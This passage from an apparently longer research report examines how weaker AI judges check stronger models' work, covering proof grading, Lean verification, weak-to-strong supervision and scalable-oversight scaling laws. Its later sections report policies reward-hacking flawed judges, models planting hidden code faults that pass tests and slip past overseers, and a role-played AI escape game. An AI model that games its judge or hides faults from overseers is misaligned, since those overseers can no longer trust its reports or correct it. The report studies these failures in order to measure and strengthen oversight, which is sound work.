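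Judging whole solutions avoids this double counting, because a solution fails if any step is wrong. GPT-4.1 still accepted about 80% of the flawed solutions. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were correct throughout. If GPT-4.1's average error rates applied to all 72, its approval would raise the chance that a solution is correct from 5.6% to 6.7%. The real figure is probably a little higher, since Claude's mistakes were the easiest to catch.

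Pandit and colleagues examined errors that Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open judge, had missed. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a general claim for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a problem into cases and left one out. The judge accepted both omissions, which are like the missing facts in medical notes.

More time to reason considerably raised the harmonic mean for gpt-oss-120B, from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick answers from gpt-oss-20B barely helped, so a team with a fixed budget should probably use it for one careful reading rather than many quick ones.

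Checking a proof may be easier than writing one. Pandit and colleagues had each of the three models that wrote solutions check its own. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that a checker may not need to be as capable as the best writers.

This only weakly supports that conclusion. A judge that accepts every step is right on the share of steps that are correct, so the comparison shows only that the models did better than accepting everything. It also didn't involve a weaker model checking a stronger one. The ranking of all the judges is evidence against the conclusion, because it roughly matched their ability to solve hard problems. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking may require a certain level of solving ability.

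### Grading whole proofs

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) considered building a benchmark from problems that ask for a proof, but the best judges cost too much at that scale. The smaller judges it tried, including gpt-oss-120B, were either too inaccurate or biased toward certain models' proofs. It went back to problems with a final answer and added a separate check of the reasoning.

Better grading procedures help. ProofGrader, an earlier method, gives a proof a whole-number score from 0 to 7 and lists its faults. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that treats the possible scores as competing options. On expert-graded solutions to the 2025 US olympiad, this method improved agreement with the experts by 26.4% over ProofGrader, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, and reduced grading error by 14%.

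Quadratic weighted kappa penalizes a disagreement in proportion to the square of its size, so giving 7 points to a proof that deserves 0 carries 49 times the penalty of giving it 1. But it penalizes scores that are too high and too low equally, so a team that mainly wants to avoid crediting flawed proofs would still need to know how often the judge passes them.

Judges can also go wrong by assuming that the statement to be proved is true. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test on university mathematics, included some problems that asked for a proof of a false statement. Some models "proved" one of these by inventing an algebraic property that polynomials in two variables don't have, and nearly every leading judge gave such an answer about 0.9 out of 1. On another problem, about networks, some models correctly showed that half of the statement was false, but judges marked them down for not proving it.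 Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview praised one such answer's insight but still took off a tenth, on the grounds that the problem was probably meant to be answered with a proof.

So the invented proof and the correct refutation could get the same score. A judge could make the same mistake with the council's report. If the council asks why subsidies reduce peak demand, and the pilot data show that they don't, the judge may penalize the report for pointing this out.

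Rejecting valid proofs is also a problem, especially at research level. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compared ordinary model judges with an agent that must confirm each suspected flaw before reporting it, using 10 invalid proofs and 11 valid ones. The ordinary judges repeatedly accepted invalid proofs and also raised pedantic objections to valid ones. The agent found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of the 11 valid ones.

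With so few proofs, the 95% Wilson intervals are wide, at 72% to 100% for catching flaws and 43% to 90% for passing valid proofs. The three valid proofs that the agent did not pass are also less clear-cut errors than they appear from the pass rate. One of them divided by a matrix's diagonal entries. The agent objected because the stated condition allowed these entries to be zero, but experts in the field assume that they are positive. Stating that assumption in the problem would have removed the grounds for the objection.

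Even scoring a judge's error reports requires some judgment. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested a style of proof between ordinary prose and formal code on known errors in mathematics papers. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, decided whether each reported error was in the same place as the known one. If an author says that Theorem 1 is wrong and the checker reports an error in a proposition inside its proof, the two reports may or may not describe the same mistake. The method beat the baseline under both a lenient and a strict rule for such cases, so this uncertainty probably doesn't explain its advantage.

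### What a proof checker settles

Lean, a proof assistant, removes most of this uncertainty. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The check is mechanical, so a student can run it on a proof by a model far more capable than any human reader. The invented property of polynomials that QEDBENCH's judges missed would have stopped the proof from compiling.

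People still have to read the statement of the theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. This version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. That is false in Lean, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement still compiles, although no proof of it could.

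A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. Such errors can be hard to find because a statement can depend on thousands of lines of definitions. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Lean's standard library. The essential definitions for the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem that the company Axiom had formally proved, took about 5,600 lines. According to Xena, the best evidence that this second statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

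Sometimes the mismatch between a paper and its Lean code is much easier to see. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model, about 45% of them with Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of these results, repeats OpenAI's warning that some results without formal versions could have issues. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted over a sign error. Of the 290 results with code, Xena counts around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never presented that corollary as the full result.

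In those 38 cases, every formal step is valid, but the code still doesn't establish the paper's headline claim. A judge can discover this by comparing the statement the code proves with the headline claim, which is far easier than following the proof. This comparison suits a weaker judge when the definitions are short and familiar, but it requires experts when there are thousands of lines of new definitions.

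Checking a formal proof can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and the blog's author ran out of memory trying to compile it. It compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The kernel can also have bugs, and Lean's developers had to deal with one in 2026. But these are ordinary engineering problems, and fixing them doesn't require anyone to follow the proof.

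### Two proofs from autumn 2026

A polytope is a shape with flat faces and straight edges, like a cube, in any number of dimensions. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that any two corners of a polytope are connected by a path along its edges whose length grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of dimensions and faces. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls leading a public collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle the conjecture. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written disproof.

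In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepted an AI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture without looking at it, because it came with a Lean certificate. Huiberts works on the simplex method, a standard way to solve optimization problems that, in its textbook form, moves from corner to corner of a polytope. Checking the argument by hand could have taken a long time, and the certificate made that unnecessary, provided that the formal statement is the conjecture people meant.

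But Lean can't show whether the result matters, and Huiberts thinks its practical relevance is limited. The smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to an answer Huiberts got from an AI model. More importantly, real simplex programs depart from the textbook method by using tricks such as slightly changing the problem's bounds. Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that a version with such changes runs in polynomial time. Kalai, who is interested in the geometry, was especially happy about the result. "The result is important" is therefore a poor criterion unless it specifies the purpose.

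The other case concerns quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force. OpenAI's model proved that the pure form of the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object, and the proof passed a computer check. A committee of five outside experts then reviewed it. By early November, they were checking whether the definitions and the statement matched the standard ones, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one.

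In a later statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The computer had already verified that the proof was valid, so the experts could spend their time checking whether it proved the right thing.

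They also found that the paper doesn't properly credit the earlier human work the construction builds on. Proof checkers don't test for this, because whether a theorem is true doesn't depend on who had the idea first. A weaker judge can check whether a paper credits specific earlier work if someone names the earlier papers and says what each contributed. Checking that it credits all earlier work is much harder, because the judge has to know the field well enough to recognize an idea that appears without its source.

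### When authors may not understand their paper

A referee who gets stuck in a proof can normally ask the author, but this doesn't work if an AI model wrote the proof and the person submitting it can't explain it. The organizers of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, expect such submissions to become more common. Their *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. They worry about a flood of submissions, more mediocre papers, and speakers who can't answer basic questions.

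The rules for STOC 2027 are experimental. Each author can appear on at most five submissions, which are public and carry their authors' names. The call for papers also requires a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work, its context and what is new. Reviewers may use AI to help check a paper but remain responsible for the verdict.

The video is additional evidence of whether the authors understand their result, but much weaker evidence of whether the proof is valid. A reviewer who isn't a specialist may find it easier to follow than the paper, which helps in judging the context and the claims of novelty. It is not a very strong test of understanding, because authors can prepare a recording with AI's help and reviewers can't interrupt it with questions. A short live conversation would be harder to fake but would take far more of the reviewers' time.

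The limit of five restricts how many papers each person can submit, but not how many people submit. The previous two conferences received about 800 papers each, and the organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. STOC's public list has 1,665. There might have been more without the limit, but reviewers still have about twice as many papers to assess as before.

### Arguments with no formal version

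Most of the reasoning in a research report can't go into Lean. Suppose the council's report argues as follows:

1. In the pilot, batteries cut peak demand by 0.4 kilowatts per home.
2. A citywide subsidy would put batteries in 30,000 homes.
3. The subsidy would therefore cut the city's peak demand by 12 megawatts.
4. Providing 12 megawatts with a new substation would cost more than the subsidy.
5. The city should therefore fund the subsidy.

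The arithmetic is right, since 0.4 · 30,000 is 12,000 kilowatts. But claim 3 requires other homes to respond as the volunteers did and their savings to occur at the same hour. It fails if the batteries all recharge together and create a new peak later in the evening. Claim 5 requires the city to need the extra capacity and to have no cheaper way of getting it. A weaker judge can easily confirm the calculation and miss all of these assumptions.

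Several narrower checks are within its reach:

- A program can redo the arithmetic.
- With the pilot data and cost estimates, the judge can compare the figures in claims 1 and 4 with their sources.
- If an expert lists the assumptions the argument needs, the judge can look for each one in the report.
- The judge can compare the wording of the conclusion with that of the evidence. "Would cut demand" is stronger than "cut demand in the pilot".

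A judge can also confirm a counterexample that someone else has found. If one person stands up at a concert, that person sees better, but if everyone stands up, hardly anyone sees better. This shows that something that benefits each home separately may not benefit the city when all homes do it. A judge needs little expertise to understand this counterexample, even though thinking of it may take a lot. This is one reason to have two models argue opposite sides in front of a judge. However, failing to find a counterexample doesn't show that none exists.

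In law, a weaker judge with the relevant statute can check whether it contains the words an argument quotes. Given a list of the conditions in a legal test, it can also check whether the argument addresses each one. It can't tell from the statute alone whether a court would count a home battery as "public infrastructure", because that depends on other cases and how much weight a court would give them. The judge may also not see the best argument on the other side. In BenGER, the German legal test, the small judge also had trouble with model-written answers.

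In philosophy, competent people often reject each other's premises, so there may be no gold label for whether an argument is sound. They are more likely to agree on whether the conclusion follows from the premises as stated, or whether a word such as "free" changes meaning halfway through. A judge still has to read carefully to apply these criteria, but doesn't have to settle the philosophical question.

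*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using AI for economic theory, proposes that a check has to come from a source that the author can't satisfy merely by getting it to agree. This principle is useful for all these fields. The paper cites a test in which even the best model produced proofs of false theorems about 29% of the time. If the policy and the judge both find it obvious that volunteers represent the whole city, the judge's approval is almost no evidence that they do. Pilot data, the text of a statute or a critic looking for a counterexample can still contradict a claim that both accept.

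Much less evidence exists on how well weaker judges check such arguments than on how well they check mathematics, so a team should test its own judge with planted flaws. It could remove a necessary assumption from a good argument or replace the conclusion with a stronger one, leaving the style unchanged. It could also include a few well-reasoned reports that reach the opposite conclusion from the one the question suggests. A judge that accepts the flawed arguments, or marks down the well-reasoned reports for their unexpected conclusions, isn't checking the reasoning.

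## Which checks fail as the policy becomes stronger

When a team adopts a stronger policy but keeps its old judge, the policy makes different mistakes, and the judge may catch far fewer of them.

### One judge, fifteen policies

In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered questions and judged the responses of all 15 models. The questions were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 language-reasoning problems. The judges had no reference answers, and they explained their reasoning before calling each response correct or incorrect. The gold label for each response depended only on its final answer.

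Strong models mostly fail on hard problems, so their mistakes could be harder to catch because of the problems' difficulty rather than how the models write. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues measured the true negative rate only on problems that every model got wrong at least once in 64 attempts, and compared one wrong answer per model on each problem. They measured the true positive rate on problems that every model got right at least once.

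True positive rates were mostly above 0.7 and approached 1.0 for answers from the strongest models, but true negative rates fell steeply as the models writing the answers became stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. The decline appeared in all three subjects and for nearly all judges. It persisted with a much larger judge, Qwen3-235B, and with other judging prompts. Two judges that reasoned at length also caught fewer errors by stronger models, though their decline was apparently less steep.

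The judge and author behind the 17% figure belong to the same model family and may share blind spots, so an unrelated judge might do better. But the rate is so low that even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct answer by Qwen3-32B, its Youden's *J* would be only 0.17.

The table shows how this could affect a policy's score. It uses the two true negative rates above, and the other inputs are invented.

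| Policy | Outputs that meet the criterion | TPR | TNR | Judge's score | Failures accepted, per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | 90% | 68% | 61% | 16 |
| New, no more accurate | 50% | 95% | 17% | 89% | 42 |
| New, much more accurate | 90% | 95% | 17% | 94% | 8 |

A policy whose mistakes are harder to see scores 28 points higher than the old policy, even though it doesn't meet the criterion more often. A much more accurate policy scores only 5 points higher than the policy with harder-to-see mistakes, although the real difference between the two is 40 points.

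The last row also shows that undetected errors can fall even when the judge is less useful. The judge misses 16 of the old policy's failures but only 8 of the accurate new policy's, because the new policy fails so rarely. That benefit disappears if the team gives the stronger policy harder work, on which it fails as often as the old policy did on easier work.

Filtering answers through a judge also helps less as the policy improves. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. When Zhou and colleagues discarded the answers that GPT-4o rejected, the gap shrank to 2.5 points, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's mistakes. The gain from filtering was largest for weak to medium models and at most about 10 points for strong ones.

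A better judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B narrowed as the models writing the answers became stronger, since both judges missed more errors. In language reasoning, both rejected fewer than half of a strong model's wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of them than GPT-4o.

### Fewer visible slips

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to the kinds of mistakes each model makes. A weak model may contradict itself or get simple arithmetic wrong, which gives the judge an obvious reason to reject the answer. A strong model may instead overlook a case early on and reason consistently from that mistake, so the rest of the solution looks sound.

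To check this, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini look through wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. These surface errors became less common as the models writing the answers became more capable. A judge can notice some of these errors with little understanding of the problem, and needs no mathematics to see that a final answer is missing.

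A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a share *v* of wrong outputs contains a visible slip, and the judge rejects these with probability *a* and the other wrong outputs with probability *b*. Its true negative rate is then

TNR = *v* · *a* + (1 − *v*) · *b*

If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1, the judge rejects 70% of wrong outputs when three quarters of them contain a slip. When only a tenth contain one, it rejects 18%. The judge still catches each kind of error at the same rate, but the easy kind has become rare. These numbers are invented, but the resulting drop is close to the fall from 68% to 17%.

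The evidence for this explanation is a correlation across 15 models, and another model identified the slips. Stronger models may also make deeper errors that are hard to find even in a clumsy solution. The explanation is plausible, but only an experiment that removes the slips and leaves the underlying errors could show how much of the decline comes from having fewer slips.

### When the judge can't solve the problem

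Judges often work out their own answer and compare it with the policy's. This works well on easy problems, but on hard ones the judge may reject a correct answer because its own is wrong. GPT-4o's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer to a hard problem.

Across all problems, better solvers were also better judges. The relationship is quite different when the problems are separated by difficulty, which Zhou and colleagues defined as the 15 models' average success rate.

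| Problems | Average success rate | Effect of the judge's own solving ability |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10–30% | Little. In mathematics, balanced accuracy levels off at about 0.65, and in the other subjects it stays flat. |
| Medium | 40–50% | Strong and steady. Better solvers are better judges, with a correlation above 0.9. |
| Easy | 80–90% | Steady up to a success rate of about 90%, then small gains in solving go with large gains in judging. |

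Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, yet their balanced accuracies as judges differed by about 0.1. A judge that can solve a problem can still miss a subtle error in someone else's solution.

On hard language reasoning problems, judges did worse than chance. This seems odd, but it can happen when a judge simply solves a multiple-choice question and accepts only answers that match its own. Suppose it finds the right option with probability *s*, there are *m* options, and wrong choices are spread evenly. It accepts a correct answer with probability *s*. It accepts a wrong one if it happens to make the same mistake, with probability (1 − *s*)/(*m* − 1). Therefore

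*J* = *s* − (1 − *s*) / (*m* − 1)

In this simple model, a judge that can't solve a task can't judge answers to it either. If the judge never solves the problem and there are three options, *J* is −0.5 and balanced accuracy is 25%. With ten options, balanced accuracy rises to 44%, because two wrong answers are less likely to match. In open-ended mathematics, chance matches are rare, so *J* is close to the judge's own success rate.

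*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) also found, using conversational questions, many about finance, that judges judged answers poorly when they couldn't answer the question themselves. Their overall agreement with people could still look good. A reference answer removes much of this problem. A weaker judge with good references agreed with experts more than a stronger judge without them.

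Someone still has to supply those references, which can be difficult even for people. In the public *No Free Labels* dataset, one annotator marked a model's response about the standard deviation of a two-stock portfolio "incorrect", and two chose "not sure". Using an unreliable reference would only replace the judge's own mistake with a mistake in the reference.

A judge with a good reference should also be less affected by how strong the policy is. If the council's report gives the wrong saving per home, the judge can compare it with the correct figure, however polished the surrounding text is. This is an inference from two separate findings. Zhou and colleagues varied the policy but gave the judges no references, and Krumdick and colleagues' result is about the value of references, not what happens as one policy improves.

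### Judges trained on older models' answers

The judges discussed so far were general-purpose models with a prompt. Some teams instead train a smaller model to judge, using examples with known verdicts. The examples come from policies that exist at the time, so the judge may learn to recognize mistakes that later policies no longer make.

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three models as judges, using three training methods. For each question, the judge had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response by the same model. Among the models that wrote the responses, the weaker, mostly older ones solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems in one of the two datasets, and the stronger, newer ones solved 42% to 50%.

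Every judge trained on the weaker models' responses to these problems was less accurate on the stronger models' responses. Training on the stronger models' responses instead always helped. When judges were trained on both good and bad judgments, the gain was 4.3 points for one 8-billion-parameter judge and 7.6 points for the 24-billion-parameter one. When they were trained on only good judgments, the gain was small.

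But judges trained on the stronger models' responses also did worse on the weaker models' responses, with one exception, so harder mistakes can't be the only cause. Suppose a stronger model's responses are *d* points harder to judge, responses from unfamiliar models lower the judge's score by *u* points, and the two effects add up. A judge that moves from weaker to stronger models then loses *d* + *u* points, while one that moves the other way loses *u* − *d*. Under this assumption, losses in both directions mean that *u* is greater than *d*, so unfamiliarity matters more than difficulty in this experiment. Difficulty also contributes, because the losses were generally larger for judges that moved to stronger models.

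This is fairly good news for teams that can retrain their judge, since training can reduce unfamiliarity. On older responses, retrained judges were about as accurate as the judges they replaced, and some were more accurate. For two of the three models, continuing to train an old judge on newer responses gave results close to those of training from scratch.

Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on new questions than on new responses to questions they had been trained on. A team that tests its judge on familiar questions will therefore overestimate its accuracy on new ones, even if the responses come from the latest policy.

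### A strong student with a weak teacher

Weak supervision can still be useful when many of its verdicts are wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an early and influential study by OpenAI, trained strong models on labels from weak ones. It worked in three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels and have it label new examples. This is the teacher.
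2. Train a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

The main result is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (large model with correct labels − teacher)

For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the large model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. Burns and colleagues found that students almost always outperformed their teachers, but by very different amounts.

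| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest teachers, but sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

The large model has already learned a lot from its original training, so the teacher's labels may only need to show it which task to do. For example, if the model can already tell which sentences express a positive opinion, rough labels can be enough to make it use that knowledge. This seems to work much less well for predicting preferences, the closest of the three tasks to judging a long output.

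Better training methods helped on some tasks. On language tasks, rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest gap between teacher and student. For chess, training a series of intermediate-sized models, each on the previous one's labels, helped. This gave only small gains on language tasks and none on preferences.

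Students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When the gap in ability was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell because the student was learning these mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of them than smaller ones.

Good results from weak supervision are no reason to trust the teacher's scores. The experiments measure how accurate the student becomes, and the teacher's labels are just as wrong at the end as at the beginning. Suppose a teacher is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and a team uses it to score two students. A student that copies the teacher exactly scores 100%, while a perfect student scores 70%, because the teacher marks it wrong on every question the teacher itself gets wrong.

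Later work partly explains when students improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of small open models on 15 tasks. On average, the teacher was right 79.2% of the time. The student was right 75.1% of the time before training, 82.5% after training on the teacher's labels, and 86.3% when trained on correct labels instead. So the student recovered about 46% of the gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct labels.

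Students gained more when they and their teachers made different mistakes (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain). Much of this reflects differences in accuracy, but a correlation of −0.35 remained after Goel and colleagues accounted for the gap between teacher and student. The student trained by the teacher was also right on 42.2% of the questions that the teacher got right but the student trained on correct labels got wrong, so some of the teacher's own knowledge had apparently transferred to the student.

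### Errors that the judge and the policy share

Shared mistakes are a more direct problem when one model judges another. If both have learned the same false claim, the judge will accept it without any persuasive writing or concealment by the policy.

Goel and colleagues measured similarity by how often two models choose the same answers, including the same wrong ones, after allowing for their accuracy:

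similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The adjustment is necessary because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. A score of zero means they agree no more often than their accuracy would predict.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without reference answers, a large set of models' free-form answers to 8,707 questions. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because more accurate models also tend to be more similar to a good judge. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

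For example, using Qwen2.5-72B as the judge would have ranked two models in the wrong order. It accepted 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, but the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%.

Shared errors can be added to the simple model of a judge that solves the question itself. If the judge would get a share *s* of the policy's failed questions right, and otherwise gives the same wrong answer as the policy with probability *c*, then

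false credit = (1 − *s*) · *c*

If the judge can solve 40% of the questions the policy gets wrong (*s* = 0.4), false credit is 12% when the policy and judge rarely make the same mistake (*c* = 0.2) and 48% when they usually do (*c* = 0.8). A stronger policy can lower *s* and raise *c*. The questions it still gets wrong are harder, so the judge will solve fewer of them, and the policy's remaining mistakes may be more like the judge's.

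Some evidence suggests that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more accurate. Goel and colleagues found this pattern when they divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. A better judge may therefore catch more errors overall but miss errors that nearly all the best models share.

Goel and colleagues measured similarity only on multiple-choice tests, and the models they used are now fairly old. They also point out that they found a correlation and did not show that similarity causes the higher scores. On RuVerBench, where the evidence was in the output, the best judges' errors overlapped by only 16% to 21%. Shared mistakes are probably a bigger danger when the judge must rely on its own knowledge than when it can compare the output with a source.

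### Oversight as the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly oversight gets harder when the stronger model is working against the weaker one. They had models play four games and gave each model separate ratings for its skill as overseer and as opponent. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the overseer's chance of winning is

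*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent − overseer) / 400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent in a specific game would win about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues took ratings of general ability from a public chatbot ranking, and a 400-point gap in general ability can mean a larger or smaller gap in a specific game. To estimate the overseer's success, they fitted a line relating general ability to skill in each role.

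| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that a model has put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

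These figures account for oversight in several steps, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so if two steps each work 70% of the time, both succeed only 49% of the time. The estimates are generally lower for larger capability gaps.

Debate looks much better than the other games mainly because a judge that guesses is right half the time. At 51.7%, the judge gains almost nothing from the debate. The other games' low success rates are not directly comparable with a judge's true negative rate, since winning a game of Mafia takes much more than one correct verdict. All four rates are extrapolated from fitted lines, not observed by Engels and colleagues.

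Backdoor Code provides evidence that stronger models don't always make less visible errors. In this task, a model had to add a fault that passed the program's tests, gave a wrong result on a chosen input and escaped the overseer's notice. Stronger models won more often, but only because they were better at producing working faults. Their working faults were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. The faults were fairly simple and often obvious to people, so the result might not hold for more sophisticated ones.

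### Which criteria fail without notice

No study here improved a policy step by step while measuring a fixed judge's accuracy on each criterion of a rubric. Zhou and colleagues come closest, but they tested the judge only on whether a final answer was right, so applying their result to other criteria is an inference. The judge is probably most likely to fail on criteria where it had been using clumsiness as a sign of error.

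The table applies this to the council's report. Its last column is a prediction in every row except the first.

| Criterion | What the judge can rely on | Likely loss with a stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| At most 3,000 words | A program's count | None |
| States that the pilot covered 1,200 homes | A sentence that matches | Small |
| Correct figures, with the right values supplied | A comparison with those values | Small |
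| Citations support their claims, with the sources supplied | The sources, and how obvious the mismatch is | Moderate |
| Correct figures, without the right values | Totals that don't add up, impossible numbers | Large |
| No false claims | Contradictions and implausible statements | Large |
| Valid argument | Obvious gaps and inconsistent steps | Large |
| Code works, judged by reading it | Careless bugs and unfinished parts | Large |
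| Nothing important omitted | Thin or missing sections | Large, if the judge could do it at all |

Tone is different because awkward writing can itself be the failure. A judge is right to mark down an awkward sentence, and a stronger policy that writes fewer of them deserves a higher score. The judge is wrong only when it uses awkwardness to decide whether a sentence is true.

A team could easily miss that a criterion has failed. The score rises, as people expect when they adopt a better policy. The judge still accepts nearly all the good outputs, so anyone who reads a few accepted reports will mostly agree with it. The judge's explanations may look as careful as before, since the judge hasn't changed.

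Measuring the true negative rate again would reveal the problem, but this takes longer as the policy improves. If the policy's failure rate drops from 10% to 2%, finding 50 failures takes five times as long, or about 500 hours at RuVerBench's pace. Using the judge's own verdicts alongside the gold labels can reduce the number of gold labels needed by at most half if the judge is no more accurate than the policy.

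A test that takes less work can show in advance whether a judge relies on visible slips. The team takes wrong outputs from an older model and has someone remove the contradictions, arithmetic slips and awkward wording while leaving the main error in place. It also makes similar edits to some correct outputs, to check that polishing alone doesn't change the judge's verdict on them. If the judge rejected 70% of the wrong outputs before the edits and only 20% afterwards, most of its apparent skill came from noticing the slips. Its error rates on the older model's outputs would then be a poor guide to how well it will judge a stronger policy.

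## What training on a weak judge's verdicts does

A more capable policy may make errors that are harder to see, even if no one intends it to. Using the judge's verdicts as a training reward adds a direct incentive for such errors, because an output that only appears to meet a criterion gets the same reward as one that does. Researchers call the result *reward hacking*, in which the policy's score rises but its outputs don't get better, or even get worse.

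### How verdicts become a reward

In rubric-based training, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the judge marks every answer on every criterion. The reward is the answer's rubric score:

*R* = Σ *w* · *g* / Σ *w*

where *w* is a criterion's weight and *g* is 1 if the judge accepts the answer on that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A common training method called GRPO then compares each answer with the others for the same prompt:

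advantage = (*R* − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. These formulas use only the judge's verdicts, so whether an answer meets a criterion affects training only if it changes the verdict.

Suppose a genuine attempt at a hard criterion succeeds 30% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of the successes and 20% of the failures. The judge accepts 0.3 · 0.95 + 0.7 · 0.2 = 42.5% of genuine attempts. If a shallow kind of answer never meets the criterion but the judge accepts it 60% of the time, training will favor it over genuine attempts. The judge may have had a true negative rate of 80% in a test before training, because such answers were rare then. On an easy criterion, where genuine attempts succeed 90% of the time, the judge accepts 87.5% of them, so training favors them over the shallow answer.

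Training can only reinforce a flaw that the policy sometimes produces. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) therefore multiplied how often the policy produced each kind of flawed answer by how often the judge accepted it. They trained a small model on mathematics problems in 36 main runs with seven judges. In all 12 runs where the policy exploited the judge, the flaw with the highest product was the first to take over. The flaw with the highest acceptance rate was the first to take over in only 6 of those runs.

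Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. With eight answers per problem and a reward of 0 or 1, an accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7 · (1 − *q*) / (8 · *q*))

where *q* is the share of the eight that the judge accepts. That is about 2.5 if it is the only accepted answer and 0.5 if it is one of six. On a hard problem, a flawed answer that gets through is often the only one to earn anything, so training reinforces it strongly.

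A judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the one with 93.3% in only one. But Lyu and colleagues had first taught the policy the flaws, because it almost never produced them on its own (19 times in 174,760 answers). When they skipped this preparation, they saw no exploitation within 300 training steps.

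Random mistakes do much less harm than mistakes that a policy can learn to cause. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), researchers trained a policy to write code, using test results as the reward, and sometimes reversed the results for all the answers to a prompt. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is multiplied by 1 − 2*p*, which is also the judge's Youden's *J* when both error rates are *p*. At *p* = 20%, the average advantage is smaller but keeps its sign. The policy trained at that rate scored within a point of one trained without errors, although the 95% interval included a loss of 2.9 points.

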